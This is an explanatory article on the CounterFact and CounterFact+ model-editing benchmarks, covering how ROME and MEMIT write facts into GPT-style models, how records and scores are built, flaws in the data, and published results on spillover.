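# The CounterFact and CounterFact+ benchmarks for model editing

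## What a model edit is and what a CounterFact record contains

CounterFact is a benchmark for model editing, the practice of changing a single fact in a trained language model while leaving everything else unchanged. Each of its 21,919 records contains one false statement to put into the model and test sentences that show how the edit affected that fact and related facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark together with an editing method called ROME. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced CounterFact+, a variant that states the edited fact before some of the test sentences. The same editing methods score far worse on this variant.

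### Facts as triples

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model gives "Seattle" the highest probability. Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, in this case (Space Needle, located in city, Seattle). A prompt states the subject and the relation, and saying that the model has "stored" an object means only that its next-token probabilities favor that object after the prompt.

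Some facts stored in a language model are wrong, and others go out of date. Retraining a large model for each correction costs too much, so Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, aim to write new facts directly into the weights. Their running example is an edit that changes the sport the model associates with Michael Jordan from basketball to baseball. Basketball is the true object, the correct answer before the edit, and baseball is the new object, which the edit should install.

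An edit has efficacy if the model now gives "baseball" a higher probability than "basketball" on the prompt used for the edit. It has generalization if this still holds when the prompt is reworded. It has specificity if the model still says that Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson play basketball. A failure of specificity is called spillover, or bleedover in some papers. An edit can easily achieve one of these properties at the expense of another. For example, a model that answers "baseball" to every question about sport has perfect efficacy but no specificity.

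### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one weight matrix in a GPT-style model. Such a model is a stack of layers, each containing a two-stage network called an MLP. Meng and colleagues treat the second stage, a matrix $W$, as a lookup table that takes a vector $k$ as the key and returns $Wk$ as the value. Their experiments on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, suggested that the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. ROME therefore intervenes at that token, in layer 18 of 48.

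Suppose the edit is to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux.

1. **Find the key.** ROME runs short texts ending in her name through the model and reads off the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the name. It averages this vector over 50 random openings, so that the key $k_*$ depends as little as possible on whatever came before the name.
2. **Find the value.** With all the weights frozen, an optimizer searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict "English" when it takes the place of the MLP's output at that token. A penalty term discourages changes in how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that she remains the same sort of thing she was.
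3. **Insert the pair.** ROME replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that the layer ordinarily receives, and ROME estimates it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. When $\hat{W}$ is multiplied by $k_*$, the denominator cancels, leaving exactly $v_*$. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing. The whole edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics card.

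The same formula shows how spillover can arise. For some other subject with key $k$, the output of the layer shifts by $v_* - Wk_*$ times the ratio

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The ratio is 1 when $k$ is Darrieux's own key and close to 0 when $k$ is the key of a subject that has little in common with hers. At values in between, the edit partly affects the other subject. The key $k_*$ encodes Darrieux but not the relation, so the new value has some effect wherever her name appears, even in sentences that aren't about languages.

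MEMIT, ROME's successor, can store thousands of facts in one operation. It spreads the change over a range of layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each new fact, MEMIT first computes what the model's internal state should be at layer 8. It then updates the layers in order, starting with layer 3, which closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and the desired one. Layer 4 closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the model's activations after updating each layer, because each update changes the activations in the layers above it. MEMIT minimizes the sum of squared errors over old and new associations together, so it may store a new fact only approximately, whereas ROME forces an exact match for the new association.

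### Why the older test was not enough

Before CounterFact, researchers usually tested model edits on zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of questions and answers. Each record in the portion that Meng and colleagues used has one fact to insert, one paraphrase of it, and one unrelated fact to check specificity. Their sample record inserts the correct year, 1958, for when the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service. To check specificity, it uses a question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended.

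Both halves of that record are too easy. zsRE edits install true answers, which a model may already give. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues report that GPT-J answers 26.4% of the edit questions correctly before any editing. Hase and colleagues had observed in 2021 that editing benchmarks often tested only changes that the model already rated as likely, which made the task look easier than it is.

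An edit about a Swiss tank is unlikely to change a model's answer to a specificity question about a date in Australian history. Editing barely changed GPT-2 Large's accuracy on these unrelated questions, which was 22.5% before editing, 22.5% after ROME and 22.4% after FT-L, a simple baseline that fine-tunes one layer and limits how far each weight can move. The model also got most of these questions wrong before editing, so on those questions an edit could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

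CounterFact uses false facts because a model should give them a low probability before editing. If the edited model gives the false statement a higher probability than the true one, the edit is the likely cause. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give the same reason for using a false example, in which the Louvre moves to Rome. The starting probability is low on average, but not for every record. Unedited GPT-J already gives the false object a higher probability than the true one on 16.3% of CounterFact's edit prompts, and on those prompts an editing method counts as successful even if it changes nothing.

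### Building the Darrieux record

Case 0 in the data is a record about Danielle Darrieux. It starts with the triple (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French) and the template "The mother tongue of {} is". Both come from ParaRel, a collection by Elazar and colleagues (2021) that pairs facts with several hand-written templates for each relation. Inserting her name into the template produces the edit prompt.

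The new object comes from ParaRel too. Meng and colleagues chose it by a weighted random draw from the objects that appear with the same relation elsewhere in the collection, so a language always replaces another language and a city always replaces another city. For Darrieux, they drew English. The record stores the plain words along with identifiers from Wikidata, an open database of facts. The relation is P103, French is Q150 and English is Q1860.

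In the official code, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, the request given to an editing method consists only of the template, the subject and the new object. The rest of the record is for the evaluator. The code's documentation for these other fields consists only of the note "Details coming soon!"

The **paraphrase prompts** use two more ParaRel templates for the same relation to test whether the edit generalizes to other wordings. For Darrieux, they end in "Danielle Darrieux, a native" and "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". The edited model should give "English" a higher probability than "French" on both.

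**Neighborhood prompts.** A Wikidata query collects other subjects that share the relation and the true object, in this case other people whose mother tongue is French. The builders put those names into the templates and sampled ten of the resulting prompts. One is "The native language of Montesquieu is", and others name Léon Blum and Raymond Barre. The answer was French before the edit and should still be French after it. Because the builders sampled prompts rather than people, François Bayrou appears in three of the ten, so the record tests only eight neighbors.

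**Generation prompts** are openings for the model to continue freely. Some approach the fact indirectly, such as "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of". Meng and colleagues deliberately repeated prompts within a record because the output involves chance and they wanted more than one continuation of each opening.

The evaluator judges the continuations by comparing their vocabulary with reference texts, which are Wikipedia passages about subjects for whom the new object is true. For this record, those subjects are native speakers of English. The reference texts are in a separate file, `attribute_snippets.json`, which is about twenty times the size of the records.

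The released record has one more field, "attribute_prompts", which contains prompts about people whose mother tongue really is English, such as George Orwell and Meryl Streep. Meng and colleagues don't use this field in any of the scores they define.

### Near neighbors and random facts

CounterFact differs from zsRE mainly in its choice of neighbors. Meng and colleagues reasoned that subjects that share a relation and an object with the edited subject lie close to it in the model's internal space, where a linear update is most likely to affect them too. In the ratio above, Montesquieu's key should overlap with Darrieux's more than the key of an Australian strike would.

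Their results fit this. FT-L on GPT-2 Large lowered the score on zsRE's unrelated questions by only a tenth of a point, but it cut the share of neighborhood prompts with the right preference from 75.7% to 61.5%. ROME cut it to 73.4%. The two benchmarks score answers by different rules, so the drops aren't directly comparable, but CounterFact is plainly more useful than zsRE here because it registers a loss of 14 points.

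*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) measured how many tokens the edit prompt shares with the prompts that should not change, and found high overlap in CounterFact and very little in zsRE. The overlap in CounterFact is expected because both kinds of prompt come from the same few templates. For example, "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is" differs from the edit prompt only in the name. Some of the difficulty that near neighbors add may therefore come from shared wording rather than closeness in meaning, and the benchmark does not separate the two.

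### Size and repetition

| Item | Distinct items in the data | Per record |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 21,919 | 1 |
| Subjects | 20,391 | 1 |
| Objects | 749 | – |
| False statements | 21,595 | 1 |
| Paraphrase prompts | 42,876 | 2 |
| Neighborhood prompts | 82,650 | 10 |
| Generation prompts | 62,346 | 3 |

Meng and colleagues report an average of 645 records per relation, which implies about 34 relations. Within those relations, the records vary mostly in their subjects, since the whole set has only 749 different objects.

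Each of the 21,919 records has ten neighborhood prompts, for a total of 219,190, but only 82,650 are distinct, so the average prompt appears in between two and three records. For example, two edits that replace French as somebody's mother tongue may well be tested with the same prompt about Montesquieu. Results from different records are therefore not fully independent, and error bars that assume independence are probably a little too narrow.

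### Flaws in the records

The paraphrase prompts include unrelated text before the paraphrase itself. The first one for Darrieux reads, in full, "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native". The second opens with a sentence about an album for Capitol Nashville. Other records have only a sentence fragment there, such as ", a British Royal Navy ship." before a question about the twin city of Saint Petersburg.

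Meng and colleagues print a sample record that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its paraphrases have no stray opening sentences, so someone who read only the paper would not expect them in the data. A later version of the data still has them, judging by the description in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). It is useful to check that an edit survives a change of context, but when a method fails on one of these prompts, either the rewording or the stray sentence could be the cause. The format may also favor ROME and MEMIT, which use random openings when they compute the new value.

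Some records are ambiguous. In case 1178, the musician Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral". Wikidata makes clear that this means pastoral music, but the prompts do not, and after a ROME edit GPT-J generated the phrase "grazing livestock in pastoral meadows" about Jakobsen. Meng and colleagues discuss this case. Case 11 is worse, because the edit changes the Austrian player Andreas Ivanschitz's sport from soccer to football, and in most of the world "football" means soccer.

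In other records, such as those for the Apple A5 (developed by Apple), the Ferrari F40 and the Porsche 911, the subject's name contains the true object. After an edit, the model can still produce the old answer by copying it from the prompt. A few relations also allow more than one right answer. Case 4 replaces Beirut with Manila as the twin city of Lyon, but a city can have many twins, so a model could learn the new fact and still correctly answer "Beirut".

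## Scoring edits on CounterFact and reading the results

A CounterFact test handles one record at a time. The test program applies the edit, runs the record's prompts through the edited model, and measures the probabilities of the true object and the new object after each one. The model also writes continuations of the generation prompts. The program then restores the original weights before the next edit. In MEMIT tests, the program instead applies all the edits before running any prompts. For those tests, Meng and colleagues first removed records that assigned different new objects to the same subject and relation.

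### The scores

Three of the scores compare the probability of the new object, $P[o^*]$, with that of the true object, $P[o^c]$. Each score also has a magnitude version, which is the average difference between the two probabilities.

| Score | Prompts | Success means | Magnitude version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy Score (ES) | the edit prompt | $P[o^*] > P[o^c]$ | EM, mean of $P[o^*] - P[o^c]$ |
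| Paraphrase Score (PS) | two paraphrases | $P[o^*] > P[o^c]$ | PM, mean of $P[o^*] - P[o^c]$ |
| Neighborhood Score (NS) | ten neighborhood prompts | $P[o^c] > P[o^*]$ | NM, mean of $P[o^c] - P[o^*]$ |

The inequality is reversed for NS because the true object is still the right answer for the neighbors. These definitions remain standard; for example, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the same three inequalities. *MoEEdit* (2026) prints the specificity inequality backwards, so an edit that left every neighbor unchanged would score low under its formula. This is probably a mistake, but the direction is worth checking before comparing specificity figures from different papers.

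A success rate doesn't measure the margin, so a new object that leads by 41% to 40% counts as much as one that leads by 99% to 1%. On GPT-2 XL, ROME and an older method called MEND have nearly the same ES (100.0 and 99.1), but the new object's average lead on paraphrases is 62.7 points after a ROME edit and only 12.2 after a MEND edit.

The overall score S is the harmonic mean of ES, PS and NS. For ROME on GPT-2 XL the three values are 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4, so

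$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100.0} + \frac{1}{96.4} + \frac{1}{75.4}} = \frac{3}{0.03364} = 89.2$$

An ordinary average would be close to S here, at 90.6. The two differ much more when one of the three scores is very low. A method with scores of 99.9, 95.8 and 6.9 has an ordinary average of 67.5 but an S of 18.1.

The remaining two scores use the text that the model writes. Generation entropy (GE) is meant to catch a loss of fluency by measuring repetition:

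$$\mathrm{GE} = -\tfrac{2}{3}\sum_k f_2(k)\log_2 f_2(k) \;-\; \tfrac{4}{3}\sum_k f_3(k)\log_2 f_3(k)$$

Here $f_2(k)$ is the share of two-token sequences in the text that are the sequence $k$, and $f_3(k)$ is the same share for three-token sequences. If a model writes only "baseball baseball baseball baseball", there is only one distinct sequence of each length, so its share is 1 and the entropy is 0. The result tables report a rescaled entropy, which is 626.6 for unedited GPT-2 XL.

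The reference score (RS) measures how consistent the generated text is with the new fact. It is the cosine similarity between the word counts of the generated text and those of the record's reference texts, with less weight on words that are common across all texts.

None of these scores measures whether the model's description of the edited subject has otherwise stayed the same. After FT-L edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift and found it easier to spot by reading the output than to measure.

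### The first results

In 2022, Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editing methods on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. FT fine-tunes one layer, and FT-L (FT+L in their paper) does the same with a cap on weight changes. KE and MEND each train a separate network to predict the weight change for each edit. The suffix CF marks versions of KE and MEND trained on CounterFact.

| Model and method | S | ES | PS | NS | GE | RS |
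|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| FT | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 607.1 | 40.5 |
| FT-L | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 621.4 | 37.4 |
| KE | 52.2 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 586.6 | 31.2 |
| KE-CF | 18.1 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 383.0 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 624.2 | 34.8 |
| MEND-CF | 14.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 570.0 | 33.2 |
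| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 | 41.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 621.8 | 29.8 |
| FT | 25.5 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 387.8 | 24.6 |
| FT-L | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 622.8 | 35.5 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 620.5 | 32.6 |
| ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 620.1 | 43.0 |

FT fails on specificity. It carries the new fact over to most paraphrases, but also gives the new object to most neighbors, including nearly 90% of neighborhood prompts on GPT-J. FT-L fails on generalization. It preserves the original object for most neighbors, but makes the new object more probable than the original on fewer than half of the paraphrases. KE and MEND have both problems. Training them on CounterFact raised PS above 95 but lowered NS below 7, as if the networks had learned to promote the new object for any subject.

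The generated text shows the same failures. One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. When KE or MEND made this edit, GPT-2 XL also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine. When ROME made it, the model still wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

ROME's advantage over FT-L is mostly in generalization. Their Neighborhood Scores on GPT-J are 78.9 and 78.6, each ±1.2 (95% confidence interval), so the test shows no clear difference in specificity. On paraphrases, ROME scores 99.1 and FT-L 47.9. The stray sentences in front of the paraphrases may favor ROME, but they can explain only a little of the gap. When Meng and colleagues left the random openings out of the key computation, ROME's S on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1, still far above FT-L's 66.9.

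In the ROME paper's human evaluation, 15 unpaid volunteers ranked passages from unedited GPT-2 XL, the ROME-edited model and the FT-L-edited model, making 150 comparisons across 50 false facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than FT-L's, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. For an edit that made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, all three raters judged ROME's passage the most consistent and FT-L's the most fluent. The generation entropy (GE) scores, 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for FT-L, do not show this loss of fluency, because GE responds to repetition and text can read badly without being repetitive.

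### NS against the unedited model

Unedited GPT-2 XL gives the true object the higher probability on only 78.1% of neighborhood prompts, so ROME's NS of 75.4 means the edits lowered NS by 2.7 points. Comparing NS with 100 would also attribute to ROME the 21.9 points that the model lacked before editing. It would also make a method look more specific on GPT-J than on GPT-2 XL merely because GPT-J starts five points higher.

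The unedited model's performance also sets a practical ceiling on S. An edit that succeeded on every edit prompt and paraphrase and left the results on every neighborhood prompt unchanged would score 91.5 on GPT-2 XL and 93.6 on GPT-J. ROME's scores are about two points lower.

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. Their fine-tuning baseline was FT-W, which discourages large weight changes with a penalty instead of a hard cap. They applied ROME's edits one after another without restoring the weights in between.

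| GPT-J after 10,000 edits | S | ES | PS | NS | GE | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| FT-W | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

MEMIT's NS of 73.7 is 9.8 points below the unedited model's 83.5. This drop is more than twice that from a single ROME edit on GPT-J, though here each neighborhood prompt is tested on a model with 10,000 edits. MEND has the highest NS of any editing method in the table, 83.0, because its edits had almost no effect, raising ES by only half a point. A high NS is therefore a good result only when ES and PS are also high.

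S also depends on which facts are tested. Among the 27 relations with at least 300 records, every method had trouble changing the sport that an athlete plays. MEMIT traded specificity against generalization on that relation and on the one linking products to the companies that own them. Papers that use different subsets of CounterFact may therefore report different scores for the same method.

### How pairwise scoring can mislead

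ES, PS and NS all use pairwise scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to two named answers. If an editing method damages a model so badly that its probabilities are unrelated to the prompt, the right answer will still be the more probable of the two about half the time. All three scores will then be near 50, and so will S.

ROME's three scores after 10,000 edits, 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2, fit this description. RS also fell from 29.4 to 3.3, so the generated text shares almost no distinctive vocabulary with the reference texts. On zsRE, where the model's top answer must be correct and guessing rarely succeeds, the same number of ROME edits cut accuracy on unrelated questions from 27.0% to 0.9%. Yet S on CounterFact is 50.3 for this collapsed model and 22.4 for unedited GPT-J. The unedited model should have a low S because it contains none of the new facts, but a collapsed model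 should not score more than twice as high. When all three scores are near 50, an S near 50 is a sign of collapse rather than partial success.

FT-W is a less obvious case. Its S of 67.6 is higher than the 66.9 that FT-L got on GPT-2 XL for edits made one at a time, and 99.4% of its edits count as successes. But its GE of 293.9 is less than half that of the unedited model, and Meng and colleagues describe the result as "complete generation failure". A model can get the relative probabilities of two words right even when it can no longer write a sentence. GE and RS are both needed to catch such cases because they detect different kinds of damage. The ruined ROME model has a GE of 589.6, which is not far below normal, since incoherent text need not be repetitive.

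Pairwise scores also overstate how often an unedited model can produce the correct answer. Unedited GPT-J assigns the true object a higher probability than the counterfactual one on 83.7% of the edit prompts in the 2,000-record test. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the same unedited model continued prompts from about a tenth of CounterFact and produced the true object within 36 tokens only 32.6% of the time. Magnitude scores on neighborhood prompts show a similar pattern. Unedited GPT-2 XL gives the true object an average lead of only 5.0 percentage points, which suggests that both objects have low probability on many of these prompts. The benchmark can therefore count a fact as preserved after an edit even if the unedited model would never have stated it.

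### High scores and where facts are stored

Meng and colleagues built ROME partly to test a theory about where GPT models store facts. The theory came from causal tracing, which runs a prompt three times. The first run is normal and saves the model's internal activations. The second adds random noise to the subject's name, which makes the correct answer much less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores the saved activations at one layer and one token. If the correct answer recovers, those activations carried the information. Across 1,000 facts, GPT-2 XL's correct answers recovered strongly when the middle layers were restored at the last token of the subject's name. MLPs contributed far more there than attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

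"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested whether the MLPs identified by causal tracing store facts. If they do, rewriting one should change a fact cleanly. The paper tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified. The paper presented this as evidence for its account of both where and how the model stores facts.

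That comparison averaged over many facts, so Hase and colleagues checked whether it holds for individual ones, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much tracing recovered at a layer and how far a ROME edit at the same layer raised the probability of the new object. If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, its edits should work best at the layers where tracing locates that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

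ROME raised the new object's probability by more than 96% of the possible amount at every tested layer except the last. Most of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer therefore probably reflects the failure of that one layer, and there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Success on paraphrases varies more, and there the choice of layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points, which is far too little to choose a layer by. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, zsRE and other editing methods. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and only some do, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, ROME's high scores show that layer 18 is a good place to write a fact, but not where the old one was stored.

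Causal tracing helped identify the last subject token and the MLPs as good targets for editing, and its averages may still be informative for some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success layer by layer in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Tracing is less dependable for a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded.

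*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* weakens the general argument that a successful edit shows where a behavior is located. It tested edits for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, where earlier work had singled out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The best possible edit to those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning all of it did, but the best possible edit to 16 random heads often worked just as well. ROME edits a different behavior and a different part of the network, but the same reasoning applies: success at one location is little evidence that the behavior is located there until someone has tried the others equally hard. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) still treats the finding by Hase and colleagues as a reason to doubt that tracing is worth the effort.

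### High scores and what the model believes

A PS of 96.4 might suggest that the model now believes the new fact, and the generated text offers some support for this. After ROME placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. The edit contained nothing about lakes, so the model must have combined the new location with information it already had about Scotland.

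Every prompt that CounterFact uses to test the new fact contains the subject's name, and ROME computes its key from that name. A prompt that refers to the subject in some other way may not produce that key, in which case the layer does not return the new value. Meng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Edits run in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. MEMIT has the same limit.

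A model can pass all of a record's tests and still give contradictory answers about the same fact. After a ROME edit makes English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, GPT-2 still answers "French" if the prompt identifies her by one of her films. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, prompts that name the tower lead to Rome, but a prompt that mentions Rome and leaves the landmark to be filled in produces the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris can still produce text that places the Eiffel Tower there. An edit to the origin of cheese changes the answers for some individual cheeses, such as cheddar, but not for "fromage". These examples are hand-picked, mostly from one small model, and the results shifted with the wording, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

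The old fact can also come back when the prompt names the subject. After ROME edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before the same words, the model completed them with Biden again.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more systematically whether implanted facts behave like ones learned in ordinary training. They checked whether Llama 3.3 70B used a false fact in related tasks, whether it kept asserting the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activations for the fact resembled those for true statements. For example, they implanted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F and asked the model to write code for a smart oven. AlphaEdit, a newer method that also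 rewrites weights directly, did poorly on all three tests. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated the fact as true often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

Their task was harder than CounterFact's. Each false fact came with a story of several paragraphs, which they had to split into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit, and a method designed for isolated facts may handle a split-up story badly. A single ROME or MEMIT edit might do better on such tests, but its ES and PS would not measure this, because none of CounterFact's prompts require the model to defend the new fact or use it in a task.

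## Testing for spillover with CounterFact+

After ROME edits GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) to place the Louvre in Rome, the edit can affect answers that have nothing to do with museums. If the prompt mentions the Louvre first, the edited model completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit also raises the scores of related words such as "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call this the problem of "loud facts", and they built CounterFact+ to detect it. The Obama prompt illustrates the problem but isn't in the dataset, whose prompts concern neighboring facts, as CounterFact's do. The team ran the first versions of these experiments at Apart Research's Interpretability Hackathon, under the title "Model editing hazards at the example of ROME".

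CounterFact is bad at detecting loud facts because its neighborhood prompts don't name the edited subject, and ROME's key comes from that name. A high NS shows only that little of the new value reaches other subjects. It doesn't measure what happens when a prompt contains the edited subject's name. In those prompts the layer returns the new value in full, and the rest of the model has to keep it from affecting unrelated predictions.

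### Building the prompts

A CounterFact+ prompt is an ordinary neighborhood prompt with the edited fact added in front as a complete sentence. For the Darrieux record, one such prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English ...". The right answer is still French, since the edit concerned only Darrieux. The record's other nine neighborhood prompts get the same opening sentence.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the test dynamic because the prompts depend on the edit. In CounterFact, the Montesquieu prompt is identical in every record that uses it, whereas in CounterFact+ it starts with a different sentence for each edit. The prompts don't adapt to the model or the editing method, so every method still faces the same test. Anyone who has the CounterFact records can generate them, because the template, the subject and the new object are all in the edit request. (A different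 dataset has the same name.)

### Results for single edits

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested one edit at a time, even with MEMIT. The last column gives the unedited model's NS on CounterFact+ minus the edited model's.

| Model and method | NS, CounterFact | NS, CounterFact+ | Shortfall on CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unedited | 0.75 | 0.46 | – |
| FT-L | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
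| ROME | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 | – |
| FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | – |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

On the original prompts, ROME and MEMIT look almost harmless. With the extra sentence, GPT-J gives the new object the higher probability on about two thirds of the prompts after a ROME edit and on 60% after a MEMIT edit. The model is favoring the new object in particular, since a general collapse would push every pairwise score toward 50%, and ROME's score of 0.14 on GPT-2 XL is far below that. On the prompts with the extra sentence, the new object leads the true one by an average of 38 percentage points after a ROME edit and 6 after a MEMIT edit, while FT-L leaves the true object about 1 point ahead.

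The main objection is that the added sentence would mislead any model, because it places the word "English" just before a question about languages, and language models tend to repeat what they have recently seen. The unedited models do get worse, with GPT-J falling from 0.83 to 0.63, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge this confound. The raw drop between the benchmarks therefore overstates the damage from editing.

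Subtracting the unedited model's score on the same prompts removes this part of the drop. On GPT-J, the remaining shortfall is 0.30 for ROME, 0.23 for MEMIT and 0.09 for FT-L, compared with 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04 on the original prompts. The objection explains a good part of the low scores, but not why ROME and MEMIT do so much worse than FT-L.

The subtraction assumes that the effects of the sentence and the edit are additive, but they may not be. An edited model might rely more on the sentence about Darrieux because the edit has made that sentence more plausible to it. Shortfalls are also hard to compare between models, because GPT-2 Medium's unedited score is only 0.46 and can't fall by more than that. ROME reduces the unedited score by about half on GPT-J and by about three quarters on the two smaller models.

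FT-L has the highest CounterFact+ score of the editing methods on all three models, but this may be partly because its edits are weak. In the earlier results, it made the new object more probable on fewer than half of the paraphrases. An edit that often fails to change the answer to a reworded question is also less likely to change the answer to a different question.

*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) used the CounterFact+ test on 150 records and found the same order, with FT-L ahead overall because of its better specificity. The scores are listed in Wizwand's collection of published results, under *Counterfactual Knowledge Editing on CounterFact (150 random samples)*. On GPT-2 XL, NS with the added sentence was 53.7 before editing, 40.9 after FT-L and 13.8 after ROME, all within three points of the figures above. The overall score S, which also includes efficacy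 and generalization, was 51.8 for FT-L and 32.3 for ROME. With the original neighborhood prompts, S was 66.9 for FT-L and 89.2 for ROME.

### Neighborhood KL divergence

NS and its magnitude version look at only two words. If the Louvre edit makes "Vatican" more likely after an unrelated prompt, neither score registers it unless the true or new object changes as well. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added Neighborhood KL divergence (NKL), which compares the whole next-token distribution before and after the edit:

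$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the unedited model's probability for token $w$, $P^*(w)$ is the edited model's, and the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. The result is averaged over the neighborhood prompts. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. NKL compares the two models directly on the same prompt, so it doesn't need the separate comparison with the unedited model that NS does. But it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones, so an edit that happened to correct a neighbor's answer would also raise it.

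Pairwise scoring can miss many of the changes that editing causes. In a later experiment, reported in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share of ordinary neighborhood prompts on which the model preferred the true object fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the model's most likely next token changed on 23% of the neighborhood prompts.

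The published NKL values are tiny, so the table gives them in millionths.

| Model and method | NKL × 10⁶, CounterFact | NKL × 10⁶, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, FT-L | 14 | 14 |
| ROME | 1.6 | 25 |
| GPT-2 XL, FT-L | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| ROME | 1.5 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 0.29 | 9.0 |
| GPT-J, FT-L | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 3.5 | 18 |
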